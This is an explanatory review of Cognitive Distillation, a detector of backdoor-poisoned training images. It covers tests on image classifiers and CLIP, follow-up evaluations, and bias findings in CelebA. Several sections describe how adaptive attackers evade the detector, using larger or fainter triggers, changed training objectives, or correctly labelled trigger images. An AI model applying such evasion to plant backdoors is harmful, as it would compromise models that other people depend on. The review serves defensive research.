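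At a poisoning rate of 5%, even a perfect detector would put only half of the poisoned images in the first set. Unlearning can still work, since Li and colleagues had found that isolating 1% of the data was enough to unlearn a backdoor even when half of the dataset was poisoned. Leaving out 27.5% of the images gives the method a margin for error, because images with ambiguous scores affect neither step.

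Networks repaired with CD-L's scores had the lowest attack success rate, averaged over 11 attacks and five architectures on CIFAR-10, and those repaired with CD-F's had the second lowest. The set of images CD-L marked as poisoned also had the largest share of poisoned images, and the set it marked as clean had the smallest. The unlearning procedure was the same for every detection method, so the improvement came from better detection.

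Huang and colleagues mention that a defender could instead train a new network on the clean set alone. The detector would then have to miss fewer poisoned images, because any left in that set can plant the backdoor again. Several attacks succeed almost every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is 175 images in a clean set of 35,000 (70% of CIFAR-10). If the original dataset had 2,500 poisoned images, the detector would have to keep more than 93% of them out of the clean set to get below that rate.

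## When mask size misleads: objections and later tests

Treating small masks as a sign of poisoning assumes that mask size measures how much evidence a network needs for its output, that the network needs less evidence for poisoned samples than for clean ones, and that few clean samples require equally little. All three assumptions hold up well for most attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but they are less secure with other networks, attackers and datasets.

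### What mask size measures

The size of a mask depends on the image, the network and the output the mask has to preserve. Huang and colleagues ran CD-L, which preserves the logits, and CD-F, which preserves the deep features, on the same networks and images, so their results show how much the choice of output matters. On GoogLeNet, the AUROC on training data for DFST was 95.83% with the logits and 67.49% with the features. For Blend, it was 73.66% with the logits and 88.62% with the features.

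CD-L had the higher AUROC on 49 of the 55 CIFAR-10 networks, which makes it the better default. But on German traffic signs poisoned with BadNets, CD-F had an AUPRC of 99.92% on ResNet-18 and CD-L only 44.90%. A defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so they can't compute these figures to decide which method to trust when the two rankings differ. Switching from CD-L to CD-F doesn't always help. On PreActivationResNet-101, where CD-L did badly against BadNets on CIFAR-10, CD-F did even worse, with an AUROC of 67.69%.

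All six architectures in the original evaluation are convolutional networks, which process an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. In their 2025 study of CLIP, which matches images with captions, Huang and colleagues (the four inventors of Cognitive Distillation and one new co-author) ran ten attacks on each kind of network. Cognitive Distillation had an AUROC above 95% for nine of the ten attacks on a ResNet-50 image network, but for only two, Blend and Nashville, on a vision transformer.

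The transformer's AUROC of 45.69% for WaNet is not very surprising, because the attack succeeded on only 12.2% of triggered images, and a trigger that rarely changes the network's output gives the detector little to find. That explanation does not fit the patch trigger, which succeeded 99.8% of the time but had an AUROC of 8.40%, an almost completely reversed ranking. Targeted poisoning, in which the attacker trains the network to match one particular image with a false caption instead of using a trigger, succeeded every time. Its AUROC was 54.63% with the transformer and 99.99% with ResNet-50.

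The patch comparison is imperfect because the poisoning rate was 0.01% for ResNet-50 and 0.1% for the transformer. The two models had the same rates for the other nine attacks, though, so a difference in poisoning rate can't explain the general decline.

On ResNet-50, Cognitive Distillation failed only against a clean-label attack, which placed the patch just on images whose captions already named the target, a banana. The attack succeeded 95% of the time, but the detection AUROC was 48.68%, no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the captions may be responsible. The usual attack gives poisoned images captions written from templates, and the repeated keyword works much like a class label. The clean-label attack keeps the original, varied captions, which might interfere with the search for a mask.

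*Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 could make confident predictions with 95% of an image masked. People couldn't make out any meaningful features in the remaining pixels, about 51 of 1,024. The paper predates Cognitive Distillation and isn't a criticism of it, but the finding raises a different question about what mask size measures. If about 51 pixels are enough for a confident label on an untampered image, it may seem odd that clean samples have large masks at all.

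This is because the pixels Carter and colleagues kept only had to maintain the network's confidence in one class, whereas CD-L has to preserve all ten logits. So a large mask means that much of the image affected the scores, not that the network used the whole object to classify it.

### Attacks designed to leave larger masks

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make poisoned samples need larger masks. Huang and colleagues tested three such adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

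They first made the triggers in the BadNets and Blend attacks larger or more visible. Detection became less accurate, but a patch had to be about as large as the main object in the picture to evade the detector. They then made the attacks weaker by poisoning fewer images or making the trigger fainter. A weak trigger has less influence on the output, so the mask has to keep more of the ordinary image. When fewer images were poisoned, Cognitive Distillation coped better than the other detectors. It coped less well with very faint Blend triggers, though those attacks also succeeded less often.

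The third test went beyond the paper's threat model by letting the attacker change the training objective so that the network would spread its attention over the whole trigger. The AUROC stayed above 80% for the patch attacks (BadNets, CL and Trojan) and for Dynamic and Blend. The attacks that alter the style of the image (DFST, Nashville and Smooth) produced larger masks, but they succeeded at most 40% of the time (15.6% in the example shown for Nashville). For FC, SIG and WaNet, the detector worked even when the attack success rate was low.

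Huang and colleagues conclude that attackers who evade detection must accept either a lower success rate or a more conspicuous trigger. Their results support this as a tendency, but these drawbacks may matter less than they seem to. A conspicuous trigger is a disadvantage only if someone looks at the images, and a dataset of tens of thousands is too large to check by eye. A trigger that works 40% of the time can still be useful to an attacker who gets several attempts.

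The figure of 80% could also still mean a considerable drop in detection. With normal training, CD-L had an AUROC of at least 99.85% on ResNet-18 for each of the five attacks in that group. BadNets still succeeded on every triggered image when trained with the changed objective, so any drop in detection there did not make the attack less successful. The test was also run on the architecture where CD-L works best, and it used only one setting for the changed objective, while a determined attacker would try many.

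*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack whose poisoned samples had larger masks than clean ones on CIFAR-10. However, the attacker alters the trained network itself, which the threat model of Huang and colleagues excludes.

### Tests on more attacks and datasets

Attackers who can only poison the data have also evaded the detector. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used CD-L as a baseline for their own detector, *PSBD*, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how far its confidence in the predicted class falls. The fall tends to be smaller for poisoned samples. They ran the original CD-L code with ResNet-18 and report the shares of poisoned and of clean training images that it flagged.

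The figures below are for a poisoning rate of 5%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 1% on the first two datasets and 2% on the third. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel photographs.

| Poisoned images flagged by CD-L | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 83.9% | 39.0% |
| Blend | 95.7% | 7.2% | 37.6% |
| Trojan | 100.0% | 51.5% | 99.0% |
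| Label-Consistent | 99.4% | 19.8% | 96.7% |
| WaNet | 43.0% | 2.2% | 40.3% |
| ISSBA | 98.4% | 44.6% | 64.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 43.2% | 2.8% | 33.1% |
| Clean images flagged (average) | 16.2% | 18.4% | 16.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the results for five of the seven attacks agree well with the original evaluation. The share of clean images flagged is also close to the 16% expected from a threshold one standard deviation below the mean.

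The exceptions are WaNet and Adaptive-Blend. In both, the attacker also adds images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These extra images presumably stop the network from predicting the target class whenever it detects a small piece of the trigger, which is the behaviour Cognitive Distillation relies on. When Huang and colleagues tested WaNet without such images on the same architecture, CD-L had an AUROC of 95.71%. Adding correctly labelled images requires no access to the training process, so their threat model covers it. However, CD-L did flag 86.3% of the WaNet images when the poisoning rate was 10%.

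A detector that misses half of the poisoned images can be nearly useless for cleaning a dataset. At a 5% poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 has 2,500 poisoned images. If CD-L finds 43% of them, 1,425 remain. Deleting everything it flagged in the WaNet test, including 14.9% of the clean images, would lower the poisoning rate only from 5% to about 3.4%, and several attacks need no more than 0.5% to work.

The traffic-sign results are worse. Huang and colleagues had tested CD-L only against BadNets on that dataset, and it did very well. Li and colleagues found that it also flagged most of the BadNets images, but only 7.2% of those with a Blend trigger, a lower share than the 19.8% of clean images it flagged. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the share of Blend images flagged rose to 46.2%.

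The most surprising result is CD-L's AUROC of 47.4% for BadNets on Tiny ImageNet. Huang and colleagues had reported 100% for BadNets on their ImageNet subset, which also has 200 classes. The two experiments differ in image size and training, since Li and colleagues used data augmentation on Tiny ImageNet and Huang and colleagues never used any.

The mask penalty α may be another reason. Huang and colleagues give one value for 32 × 32 images and a smaller one for 224 × 224 images, but none for 64 × 64 images. At that size, the penalty for a full mask is 41 with the larger value and 4.1 with the smaller. Li and colleagues say they followed the original settings but don't state which value they used. A better α might have given CD-L a fairer test, but a defender with a new dataset would have to make the same choice without an AUROC to guide it.

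Li and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method, PSBD, was better. On average, it flagged at least 93% of the poisoned images on each dataset and no more than 19% of the clean ones. But PSBD needs extra clean images, and Li and colleagues gave it a set equal to 5% of the training data. CD-L was competitive with the other baselines. On Tiny ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 10%, it flagged an average of 73.4% of the poisoned images, the highest share of any baseline. SCALE-UP came close with 72.2% but flagged more clean images than CD-L.

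Uneven results of this kind are common among backdoor defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet, and about 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence. The original evaluation of Cognitive Distillation was fairly thorough by these standards, since it included adaptive attacks and larger photographs, but 55 of its 64 networks were CIFAR-10 classifiers.

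Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with other defences, whose effectiveness varied greatly with the dataset and the architecture. These defences didn't include Cognitive Distillation, but they did include two other detectors of poisoned samples, Spectral Signatures and SCALE-UP. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, attacks at a poisoning rate of 5% still succeeded 79.6% of the time on average after Spectral Signatures and 78.0% after SCALE-UP. The poisoned images these detectors missed were enough to keep the backdoors working.

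### Small masks in honest data

A clean image can have a small mask if the network has learned a shortcut, an easy cue that happens to go along with the label. Huang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as gender, hair colour and makeup. They trained a ResNet-18 with a separate classifier for each attribute, then used CD-L to select the 0.5% of faces with the smallest masks for each classifier.

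They measured how much the selected faces differed from the whole dataset with a bias score:

s = (P_small − P_all) / max(P_all, 1 − P_all).

P_all is the share of all faces that have some attribute, and P_small is the share of the selected faces that have it. Suppose 15% of all faces have blond hair, but 95% of the faces with the smallest masks do. The score is (0.95 − 0.15) / 0.85 ≈ 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. A negative score means that the attribute is rarer among the selected faces than among all faces.

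For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores, which matches a bias in CelebA that other researchers had already described. Among all pairs of attributes, those with scores above 0.8 or below −0.8 included several familiar stereotypes, such as the links between men and various kinds of beard and between makeup and arched eyebrows.

Brown and black hair had negative scores for gender, which Huang and colleagues take to mean that gender is harder to predict for people with these hair colours. They also point out that blond hair excludes the other colours, and this alone could produce the negative scores. If nearly all the selected faces are blond, few can have black hair. Under the formula, an attribute that 15% of faces have also can't score below −0.18, even if none of the selected faces has it.

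The score identifies faces with small masks, but not the features the network used. If the selected faces were mostly women, makeup would be more common among them even if the network had ignored it. The example masks do cover the parts of the face that a person would associate with each attribute, which is some evidence that the network used those parts. A more direct test would be to change the hair colour in a photograph and see whether the prediction changes, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

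These faces are false positives in a search for poisoned images, and deleting the images with the smallest masks could remove a disproportionate number of blond women with heavy makeup. Huang and colleagues recommend examining images with small masks even in a dataset without a backdoor, because these images may point to a bias.

A dataset can contain something that works like a backdoor even if nobody poisoned it. In their study of CLIP, Huang and colleagues examined an unpoisoned copy of CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. They found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption (about 0.03% of the dataset). They used a variant of Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger pattern from a network trained on this data. Adding the pattern to ordinary photographs produced the associated prediction 92.38% of the time. They recovered a similar trigger from a public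 model trained on a larger collection, and it worked 98.92% of the time.

They found the cakes with a detector that looks for isolated points among the network's internal features, so the result doesn't show whether the cakes have small masks. That detector took 15 minutes, while Cognitive Distillation took 11.2 hours on the same hardware. The cakes also make it harder to define a false alarm. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted them, so a test that counts only deliberate poisoning would score them as clean, even though an attacker could use the trigger.
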